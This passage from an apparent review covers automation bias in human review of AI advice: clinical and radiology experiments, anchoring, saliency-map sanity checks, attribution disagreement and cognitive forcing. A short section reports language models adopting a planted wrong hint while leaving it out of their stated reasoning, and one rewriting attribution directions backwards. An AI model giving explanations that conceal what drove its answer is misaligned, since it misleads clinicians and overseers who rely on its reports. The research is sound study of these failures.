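This is the best result for human review in any of these experiments, and the conditions favoured it. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the share that physicians stopped. The physicians had also chosen their own doses a moment earlier and were under no time pressure. They knew that the AI had done well on past records but had not been tested on new patients, which is a much better reason for caution than a reported accuracy of 96%.

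The explanations on the screen do not seem to have helped. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses to analyse where 19 of the physicians looked. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. Nearly all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation itself. Their eyes rested on each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe scenarios and 75 times in safe ones, a difference too small to be reliable with so few physicians.

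Studying the explanations more closely might not have helped much, because the researchers used the same explanations for each patient's safe and unsafe doses, so nothing in them could have exposed the error. The physicians also did not look back at the chart, monitor or mannequin more often after an unsafe recommendation. They may have compared the AI's dose with their own and seen that it was far off. This would work much less well for a dose that was only slightly too high.

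### When errors are rarer

Half of the AI advice was wrong or biased in Jabbour's experiment and in the heart-sound experiment, as was a third in the simulated ward. In Jabbour's experiment, a sound model without heatmaps raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a biased one lowered it by 11.3. Given those effects, clinicians would be more accurate on average with the AI if fewer than about 20% of their patients received biased predictions. Even then, the AI could seriously harm one group. If a model treated old age as a sign of pneumonia, for example, patients over 80 would suffer most of the harm.

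If only one dose recommendation in 20 were unsafe, physicians who behaved as they did in the simulated ward would stop about 42 unsafe doses and 276 safe ones for every 1,000 recommendations. These overrides might still be worthwhile, since an unsafe dose can kill, but staff who found that most of their interventions were unnecessary might start to intervene less.

Clinicians may find errors harder to catch when a system makes fewer of them. Schlicker and colleagues warn that long use of an accurate system may increase trust and erode the skills needed to check it. They also expect tiredness and competing demands to make review harder than it was in their quiet test rooms. An editorial published with Jabbour's study, which AuntMinnieEurope quotes, makes a similar point about time pressure. On the other hand, a physician on a ward can order another test, ask a colleague or look at the patient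 again an hour later, which participants reading written cases could not do.

Hit rates from such experiments are therefore poor estimates of what happens in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives a similar warning about an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists followed many wrong suggestions on mammograms. In that experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, and all the suggestions came from a simulated system, not one in clinical use.

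Researchers cannot ethically give clinicians dangerous advice about real patients, so trials in clinics must look for indirect signs of overreliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the two sets, which suggests that physicians were not simply copying the chatbot's text. They may have been thinking for themselves or have agreed with most of what the chatbot wrote. The comparison did not test how they would respond to a wrong assessment.

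## What domain knowledge adds: novices and experts compared

Most participants in the clinical experiments were qualified, but wrong advice still misled many of them. To measure how much their training protected them, researchers have to give the same cases and the same wrong advice to people with different levels of knowledge.

### Radiologists with more and less experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. Each read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, the screen showed a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

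| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| Someone who copied every suggestion | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the right category more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though still less than half the time. They were the only group to do better overall than someone who accepted every suggestion, and only by about one percentage point.

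According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not compare these results with readings done without AI. The inexperienced radiologists might therefore have made some of the same mistakes anyway. This makes little difference to a hospital that relies on them to catch errors, because the wrong category goes uncorrected either way. But it matters for deciding whether they need more medical training or more willingness to disagree with the AI.

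*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) included the missing comparison and used real mistakes by commercial software. Nine radiologists, three at each level of experience, looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall that can burst) on 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with the software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the software had flagged a normal vessel, such as a loop or a funnel-shaped branch, as an aneurysm.

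Without the software, the inexperienced and very experienced radiologists were equally likely to be certain that the flagged spot was normal, at 19 of 30 readings for each group. With the software, the inexperienced group was certain in only 7, while the very experienced group stayed at 19. The moderately experienced group went from 18 to 14, which could be chance. The inexperienced radiologists apparently knew enough to recognise many of these vessels as normal, but not enough to be sure once the software flagged them. With the software, they recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false alarms, compared with 9 without it.

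The software also raised their detection of real aneurysms from 69% to 100%, while the very experienced radiologists, who already found 94%, had little to gain. But each group had only three people, and the researchers had first shown everyone five correct detections to build trust. The results on false alarms also don't show whether an expert would notice an aneurysm the software missed.

### Specialists and other physicians

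*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients and received wrong advice about two of them. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI. Being told this made no clear difference to diagnostic accuracy.

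| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis despite wrong advice, both times | 28% | 17% |
| Right diagnosis despite wrong advice, once | 44% | 41% |
| Wrong diagnosis both times | 28% | 42% |

These figures mean that radiologists reached the right diagnosis in about 50% of the cases with wrong advice, and the other physicians in about 38%. With right advice, those rates were 40 and 38 points higher. Wrong advice therefore reduced radiologists' accuracy about as much as the other physicians', and radiologists were still more accurate because they were better at reading X-rays to begin with.

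Radiologists noticed that the wrong advice was poor and rated it well below the right advice, while the other physicians saw much less difference. But a physician can notice that advice is poor without knowing the correct diagnosis. In two of the cases with large drops in accuracy, the physician needed to know that readers often overlook disease behind the heart and at the very top of the lungs. A physician who doesn't know to look there can't tell that the advice left something out.

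Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, studied 21 clinicians, of whom 11 had completed their medical training. Each read four children's records and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, they had software that underlined sentences matching the diagnostic criteria and suggested a diagnosis.

| Correct decisions | Trainees | Fully trained clinicians |
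|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 13 of 20 | 15 of 22 |
| With a right suggestion | 11 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| With a wrong suggestion | 0 of 4 | 4 of 6 |

The trainees never overruled a wrong suggestion. The fully trained clinicians overruled most of the wrong ones, but also 7 of the 16 right ones. At those rates, the clinicians' review would improve accuracy only if the software were wrong more than about 40% of the time. However, the last row contains just ten decisions, and there would be about a 7% chance of a gap that wide even if training made no difference.

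The researchers had also accidentally left in one record a sentence stating that the child had autism, while the software suggested that the child did not. Two of the six clinicians who saw that suggestion made the right decision, compared with three of the six who read the record without the suggestion. Some may have ignored the sentence because they had been told to decide for themselves.

### Estate agents and a false asking price

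An expert's own estimate is a useful check only if nothing has already distorted it. In 1987, Northcraft and Neale asked estate agents and students to tour a house and value it, giving different people different listing prices. Both groups valued the house more highly when the listing price was higher. The highest price, $149,900, still influenced the agents who saw it, even though their average valuation was 14% lower, at $128,754, according to EdgeProp.

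*Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* describes a later field experiment in which agents had an anchoring index of 67%. This index is the difference between two groups' estimates divided by the difference between the prices they saw. If two groups of agents saw listing prices $60,000 apart for the same house, their valuations would differ by about $40,000.

Agents may also be less aware than amateurs of the listing price's influence. In one such experiment recounted by interest.co.nz, 81% of agents said it had not affected them, compared with 63% of people outside the trade, although the two groups' valuations were not very different.

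In a real sale, the asking price is some evidence of a home's value, because sellers' agents often base it on recent sales nearby. But the Zestimate also uses the asking price, so an agent who has read the listing cannot check the estimate fully independently.

### How knowledge exposes an error

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud to learn what people do when they override a prediction. Half used a short profile to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read an online biography and chose the person's profession from a list of five. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with an AI's predictions, 6 of which were wrong. Neither task needed specialist training, but participants used what they knew in three ways.

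Some participants had their own sense of the answer. One rejected a prediction about a truck driver's income, knowing that hauling private goods can pay well. Others had a sense of which features matter. One, reading about an "adjunct clinical lecturer", noticed that the model had relied on "university" but not on "adjunct", and concluded that its prediction of "professor" was wrong. Participants also distrusted predictions where they expected models to fail, such as those that relied heavily on gender or concerned an unusually written biography.

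Having their own sense of the answer seems to have helped participants a great deal. When the AI was wrong, participants who had been right on their own gave the right answer again in 37 of 69 cases, while those who had been wrong found the right answer in only 13 of 87. Part of this gap probably arose because some cases were easier than others. Confidence in one's own answer also contributes to errors. When the AI was right, participants who had initially been wrong still gave the wrong answer in 26 of 77 cases.

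Chen and colleagues showed people two kinds of explanation for an AI's predictions of incomes and professions. Feature attributions made people more likely to accept wrong predictions. Overall accuracy with them was 61% for incomes and 64% for professions, close to the 61% and 60% that people achieved alone. The other kind of explanation showed two similar past cases, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. With these, people were right 71% of the time on both tasks, better than the AI's 62.5%.

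The similar cases sometimes revealed the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong about the current case, participants reached the right answer 20 times out of 23 if it had also been wrong about both similar cases, but only 9 times out of 33 if it had been right about both. The sample was small and unusually technical, with 42% describing themselves as experts in machine learning, but people don't need that expertise to see that the AI was wrong to predict "teacher" for two professors.

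How much of this knowledge a lay user has depends on the subject. Someone who has been house-hunting for months has a rough idea of what a local two-bedroom flat should cost, but probably has no independent estimate of a patient's risk of sepsis or a stranger's risk of default.

Lay users also tend to know the direction of an effect better than its size. They could spot the error in an explanation where extra floor area lowered a house's price, but they have no basis for judging whether high lactate should add 5 or 14 points to a sepsis score.

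Few lay users know where models tend to fail, but this is the easiest kind of knowledge to provide, for example by showing a loan officer how far off the AVM's estimates were for the last few similar houses.

### Heatmaps that helped experts

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the best case for combining expertise with explanations. It reports two experiments, one with 48 workers at a Siemens electronics factory who checked 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects, and another with 113 American radiologists who checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. All participants saw a score from an AI, and half also saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced the score.

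| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty boards (or diseased lungs) that people found and the share of sound ones they cleared. Both groups with heatmaps did slightly better than the AI alone, which scored 95.6% on the boards and 82.2% on the X-rays.

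The factory workers became better reviewers, following more of the correct predictions and overruling more of the wrong ones. The radiologists improved only because they rejected fewer correct predictions. They overruled a smaller share of the wrong ones with the heatmap than without it.

Whether the radiologists did better than the AI depends on how much worse it is to miss a lesion than to report one that isn't there. With heatmaps, they found 90% of the lesions, compared with 71% for the AI, but they also saw lesions on about 23% of the clear X-rays, compared with 7% for the AI. Counting every image equally, the radiologists were right about 79% of the time and the AI 90%.

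The factory experiment differed in several ways from those in which explanations failed. The heatmap showed workers where to look, and they had a picture of a faultless board for comparison. A missing component, or a speck of dust that has caused the software to make an error, is visible in seconds. In Jabbour's experiment, by contrast, clinicians could detect the model's bias from the heatmaps only if they realised that it was using irrelevant information.

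The AI was also right far more often than in Jabbour's experiment, where half of the predictions came from biased models. The AI's published accuracy implies 5 wrong predictions out of 200 on the boards and 5 out of 50 on the X-rays. When an AI is that accurate, following it more often tends to raise people's accuracy. Senoner and colleagues offer the related explanation that seeing biased predictions may have made Jabbour's participants trust the sound ones less, which would shrink the benefit of the heatmaps.

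Expertise may explain less of the factory result than it seems to. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with untrained people on Mechanical Turk, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. Participants saw a reference picture beside the board, which gave them much of the knowledge they needed.

Marks on an image may help less-specialised physicians in the same way. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians advice that was always right, sometimes with the relevant area marked. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 points among internal and emergency physicians and by 3.4 points among radiologists, though the second gain could be due to chance. Since anyone who accepted all the advice would have scored perfectly, the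 experiment did not test whether physicians could catch wrong advice.

### Knowledge of medicine, knowledge of AI, and seniority

Experts differ from novices in more than knowledge. A very experienced radiologist is more used to defending an opinion and less likely to have a supervisor who asks why the report contradicts the software. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to follow up a positive finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, and knowing more about blood vessels would not remove that pressure.

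In the 2021 X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, more experienced radiologists made more accurate diagnoses overall, but neither experience nor anything else the researchers measured predicted which physicians would give a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. Dikmen and Burns came closer to isolating the effect of domain knowledge by giving some lay investors facts about lending. Those investors relied less on the assistant when it was wrong than investors who didn't receive the facts.

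There is less evidence on the effect of knowing about AI. In the 2023 experiment, physicians who said they knew more about AI were more accurate, but Gaube and colleagues note that radiologists also rated their AI knowledge higher. The physicians in Qazi's study had all taken a course on language models, but wrong advice still misled them. In the think-aloud study, the participants who mentioned AI's general weaknesses mostly had machine-learning experience, but that experience had no clear effect on the results.

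In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians needed knowledge of AI to suspect that the model was relying on a shortcut, and medical knowledge to see that the highlighted bone was not evidence of pneumonia. A reviewer who knows only about AI may come to distrust every output.

### Losing the skill that checking needs

Expertise protects patients only while clinicians maintain it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare unassisted colonoscopies from before and after its introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

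Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. Over three months after it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined on days without the software. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those patients.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so some other change may explain the fall in the detection rate. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. It occurred at all four centres, although The Hospitalist reports that its size varied greatly. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, which suggests that the doctors were mainly missing less dangerous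 growths.

Three months also seems too short for people with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to forget how to recognise a polyp. The researchers suggested, according to Scientific American, that clinicians who use such tools continuously can become less motivated and less focused. If so, the doctors may still recognise polyps as well as before but no longer search for them as hard. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 2026 review, concludes that evidence of this kind does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

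The Polish study measured how well doctors search without software. It did not measure how well they check software, but a doctor can notice a polyp the software missed only by searching as if the software were not there. In the aneurysm study, radiologists at every level read faster with the software, averaging 136 seconds per scan instead of 179, and Kim and colleagues report that readers thought it encouraged complacency. The faster reading is a benefit only if the radiologists would not have used the extra time to find something the software had missed.

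The risk may be greater for people who are still learning. The inexperienced radiologists could recognise many of the false alarms as normal when they read the scans unaided. A trainee who always sees the software's marks first gets less practice at making that judgment and fewer chances to discover that it was right.

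## Whether explanations tell users what they need to know

An explanation can describe a model accurately without revealing that the model is dangerous. Suppose a hospital uses a small, invented model to estimate the risk that a patient with pneumonia will die. For an elderly patient with low blood pressure and asthma, the model adds up these points:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.0 |
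| Age | +0.8 |
| Low blood pressure | +0.6 |
| Asthma | −0.5 |
| Total | −1.1 |

The points are log-odds, and this formula converts the total into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

The patient's risk is 25%. Without asthma, the total would be −0.6 and the risk would be 35%. If the hospital admits everyone whose risk is at least 30%, this patient goes home because of the asthma.

A feature attribution that reads "Asthma: −0.5" accurately reports that the model subtracts half a point from the patient's risk score. But users can see why this is unsafe only if they know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, which the screen doesn't show.

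### How asthma came to look protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that a neural network made the most accurate predictions. A less accurate system produced rules that people could read, including the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

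Patients with asthma did die less often than other patients in the records, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana writes that nobody needs a medical background to question a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. But it took doctors to explain the pattern, and they added that people with asthma probably notice trouble with their breathing and seek help sooner.

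The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern and decided not to use it on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem but could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially intensive treatment.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on 4,352 others. The model has a graph for each of 46 features, showing how many points each value adds or subtracts, and ten more graphs for pairs of features. The asthma pattern reappeared. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. The old rules had not shown these two patterns, and the researchers suspected they had the same cause as the asthma pattern.

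An expert can repair such a model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph. In the invented model, deleting the term raises the patient's predicted risk to 35%, and changing it to +0.5 raises the predicted risk to 48%. The expert has to use medical knowledge to choose between these changes, because the records contain little information about what happens to asthma patients who don't get intensive care.

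Whether the pattern needs repair depends on how people will use the prediction. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting its costs would want to keep the pattern, since patients with asthma did survive more often under the care they received.

### What an accurate attribution leaves out

An attribution divides a prediction among the model's inputs, so it leaves out anything that isn't an input. If a patient's oxygen level is dangerously low but the model has no field for oxygen, the list of attributions will still look complete.

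An attribution also does not show whether the training data recorded the right outcomes, or recorded them correctly. The pneumonia records showed which patients died after treatment, but the hospital needed to know which patients would die without it. If a lender's records wrongly list some repaid loans as defaults, the attributions will accurately describe a model trained on those errors.

The rows also add up to the model's prediction even when the prediction is poorly calibrated. If 40% of the patients scored at 25% actually die, the points for each of them still total −1.1. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit model that came with attributions for its predictions but failed the calibration standard they had set.

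Attributions also don't show users when a case is unlike the training data. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital entered a true pulse of 80, the attribution would still give a number for heart rate, but the model would have had no examples to base it on. Caruana and colleagues noticed the gap from the odd shape of the graph, but a nurse looking at one patient's attribution would see only the number.

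### Heatmaps and scrambled models

The attributions discussed so far have been faithful, meaning that they are true to the model. For complex models, researchers have to test for faithfulness. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two simple tests for heatmaps. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels. A heatmap that reflects what a model has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

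Two heatmap methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same picture however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Two others, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test because their pictures changed. Several more gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network was random, although the values behind the picture had changed. The methods that failed produced pictures much like those from an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the model. A physician might find such a picture convincing because it outlines the lung neatly.

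*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every heatmap method that left the network's gradients unmodified responded to scrambling of the network's weights, but that the results depended on how the weights were scrambled. Passing such a test only shows that a heatmap changes when the model changes, and the heatmap can still be wrong about what drives a prediction.

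Explanations would be most useful to a hospital if they exposed shortcuts in a model that nobody knew about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether they can by planting shortcuts. They trained a model to judge bone age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital's tag to every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. The model learned to rely on the tag. Heatmaps highlighted the tag on images that had one, but so did heatmaps for a sound model that ignored it. On images without a tag, the heatmaps gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. When the shortcut was a slight blur in the background, the explanation methods did not reliably reveal it even on blurred images.

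The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. People who did not know about the shortcut gave the flawed model a median rating of 4 out of 5 without an explanation and 3 with one. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only among people whom the researchers had warned about possible shortcuts and given a tool that measures how much a prediction depends on a named concept, such as stripes. The tool can test only for concepts that someone has thought to name.

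*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more hopefully, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare explanations. Still, the 2022 result fits Jabbour's experiment, in which heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from biased models.

### When explanations disagree

Two explanations of the same prediction can also contradict each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attributions at work, and 21 said they had often encountered such disagreements. One had seen a loan refusal where one method counted a bankruptcy as a reason to refuse the loan and another counted it as a reason not to.

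The researchers then compared six methods on several kinds of data. Disagreement was greater on records of 1,000 German loan applicants, which had 20 features each, than on records of criminal defendants, which had seven. In a follow-up study, they showed conflicting explanations to people who worked with these methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. A loan officer is unlikely to do better, and would normally see only one explanation.

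Some disagreement arises because the methods answer different questions. For a model that simply adds up points, SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between the patient's value and the average value in a comparison group. If 10% of the comparison group has asthma, our invented patient's asthma counts for

−0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = −0.45

If 40% of the comparison group has asthma, it counts for only −0.30. For a patient without asthma, the formula gives +0.05 or +0.20, depending on the group, so the display would list "no asthma" as raising the risk. These figures are all correct, but a nurse who doesn't know the comparison group can't interpret them properly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends checking for such differences before concluding that a method is unreliable. It also cites a proof that no attribution method can have all of a short list of properties that people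 would intuitively want.

Explanations also depend on the choice of model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared SHAP values from models that made the same predictions, across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the models ranked the features in substantially different orders. This was mostly because the models were of different types. An ensemble of trees, for example, can use combinations of features that a weighted sum can't represent. Each explanation may describe its own model correctly, but a rejected applicant who hears that the main reason was income might have heard a different reason from another lender whose model made the same decisions.

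The size of an attribution seems especially fragile. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), grouping one numerical input into bands greatly changed its SHAP value in up to 94% of cases where the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of features hardly changed. The ranking can differ between methods, however. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions for slightly altered versions of a case. The two methods' top-ten lists for the credit model shared eight features, but in a different order. Users can therefore rely more on which features appear on a list than on their order or exact values.

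### Written reasons

Some developers have a language model turn attributions into sentences, because few loan officers want to read a column of log-odds. Pratama and Tseng tried this with a small model. Their prompt included the applicant's details, the predicted risk and the four most important factors, each marked as raising or lowering that risk. They asked the model to name at least three features and describe how they changed the risk. In one case they checked, the model wrote that three of the four factors had increased the applicant's risk when, according to the attributions, they had reduced it. One case doesn't give an error rate, but it shows that a language model can reverse a factor's direction even when the prompt states it. The sentences read well, so a loan officer would have had to compare them with the numbers to find the mistake.

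When a language model makes the prediction itself, there are no attributions to compare with its stated reasons. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 medical exam questions and had them name the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only about 9%.

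Deletion tests can make reasons look worse than they are. If fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray all point to pneumonia, deleting any one of them leaves the diagnosis unchanged, even though all three are good reasons for it. This may be why deletions changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones, since easy questions tend to contain more clues than necessary.

Planting a known influence on a model's answer gives clearer evidence. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical questions to GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a hint, the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. When given a hint naming a wrong option, they chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. The hint must have caused most of these answers, yet GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned it in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in only about half.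 The researchers searched for mentions automatically and may have missed subtle ones.

A physician who includes a suspected diagnosis in a question may be prompting the model to repeat it. If the model returns the same diagnosis with several medical reasons, the physician could mistake it for an independent second opinion and count the same evidence twice.

Some models mention such influences more often. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested models trained to work through problems at length. When a cue in the question influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary DeepSeek model. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that such models' explanations were also more faithful, though not entirely so, on questions without planted hints. A reader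 still can't tell from a single explanation whether it leaves out the real cause.

These are all failures that nobody intended, but people can also design models or explanations to mislead.

### Do people read them?

Even a faithful explanation helps only users who read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In one task, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw this task did not follow it. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

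People probably read more than the 87% figure suggests. The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest task, where everyone's first choice was right and the AI agreed, and Spillner and colleagues admit that they hid it too well. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the second step when the AI disagreed with them. Skipping an explanation when the AI agrees saves time, but it makes people least likely to notice a mistake that they and the AI share.

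Longer reading did not necessarily help. People took about four times as long over explanations in full sentences as over suggestions without any explanation. Yet participants with no experience of AI who read the sentences switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong and they were right (73.3% of cases) as when it was right and they were wrong (76.7%). For participants with AI experience, the figures were 36.9% and 51.1%.

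If the content matters so little, an explanation with no content might also reassure people. Researchers call such explanations placebic. An example is "The system recommends this because its algorithm calculated it." *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 study of placebic explanations by Eiband and colleagues as evidence that explanations can produce blind trust. Spillner's results are compatible with this, but they can't show that empty explanations reassure people, because the explanations Spillner used contained real information about the model.

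Zhang and colleagues also found a case where the content of an explanation helped. They asked 200 people to identify professions from short biographies, with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI made people less likely to accept its mistakes when the biography was easy, but not when it was hard. Readers of a hard biography probably had no firm answer of their own to compare with the AI's. Highlights may therefore do little to help physicians catch an AI's mistakes in difficult diagnoses, where they would most want assistance.

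### Testing models or making them readable

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that hospitals should stop relying on explanations of single predictions and instead validate models thoroughly by checking their predictions against outcomes in many patients. Part of their argument, as Afolabi and colleagues summarise it, is that attributions show which features mattered but not what the model learned about them, so a model using a crude shortcut can appear to be reasoning. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, including Ghassemi, propose that qualified experts test and certify systems instead of trying to explain them afterwards.

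Rudin drew a different conclusion from the same weaknesses in 2019. According to Pratama and Tseng, Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models designed to be understandable. Afroogh and colleagues make a point that supports this view: if an explanation captured everything a complex model did, it would be a readable replacement for that model. An incomplete explanation can still be useful, but its reader doesn't know what is missing.

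The two sides largely agree about explanations added afterwards, and Afroogh and colleagues exempt readable models from their criticism. They disagree about whether a hospital should use a complex model that has passed every test but that nobody can read.

The asthma case supports Rudin's argument. On one of the project's datasets, the neural network gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived in 86% of pairs, compared with 77% for a simpler model. The network did well partly because asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. Testing it on records from another hospital that treated asthma in the same way would probably not have exposed the problem either. Letting the network decide who went home would have exposed it, but only by harming patients.

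Making a model readable need not make it much less accurate. On the pneumonia data, Caruana's readable model scored 86%, against 85% for two complex models on the same measure. Lenders may face a harder choice between readability and accuracy, since Pratama and Tseng report that complex credit models beat simple ones by a margin that institutions are unwilling to give up.

But even a model that is readable in principle can be too large to read. Caruana and colleagues built another model, with 3,956 features, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They illustrated it with six terms for each of three patients. Even in the smaller pneumonia model, they could not tell whether a jump in risk at age 86 reflected how doctors treated older patients or was an accident of the data. Readable weights also don't reveal poor calibration, and in the New York apartment experiments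 they made lay users worse at correcting an obvious error.

However, reading a model can show the people testing it what to investigate. Once the researchers saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk, they could ask doctors how hospitals treated patients with asthma, and they got an answer without sending any patients home.

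## Experiments that change how people review

People often skip explanations, so researchers have tried changing the review procedure as well as the display. Some use cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an output. Others make outputs easier to check or ask people to check fewer of them.

### Answering first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds of forcing on 199 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI listed the ingredients and suggested replacements. For a quarter of the meals, its list left out the main source of carbohydrate, so it suggested replacing something else.

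One forcing design required people to answer before they saw the suggestion, then let them revise. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. The researchers found no reliable differences between these designs, so the table combines the results.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person found the main carbohydrate source | 49% | 8% | 27% |
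| AI wrong: person followed it | – | 64% | 48% |
| All meals: person found the main carbohydrate source | 42% | 56% | 57% |

With forcing, people corrected about three times as many of the AI's mistakes, but they still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Forcing hardly changed overall accuracy. The averages imply that people with forcing were right on about 67% of the meals the AI got right, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. At those rates, forcing raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time.

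Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. When they also had to choose a good replacement, the designs clearly helped only those who said they enjoy demanding thought. Those participants answered correctly in 11% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 2% without the designs. The rise for everyone else, from 3% to 6%, could be due to chance.

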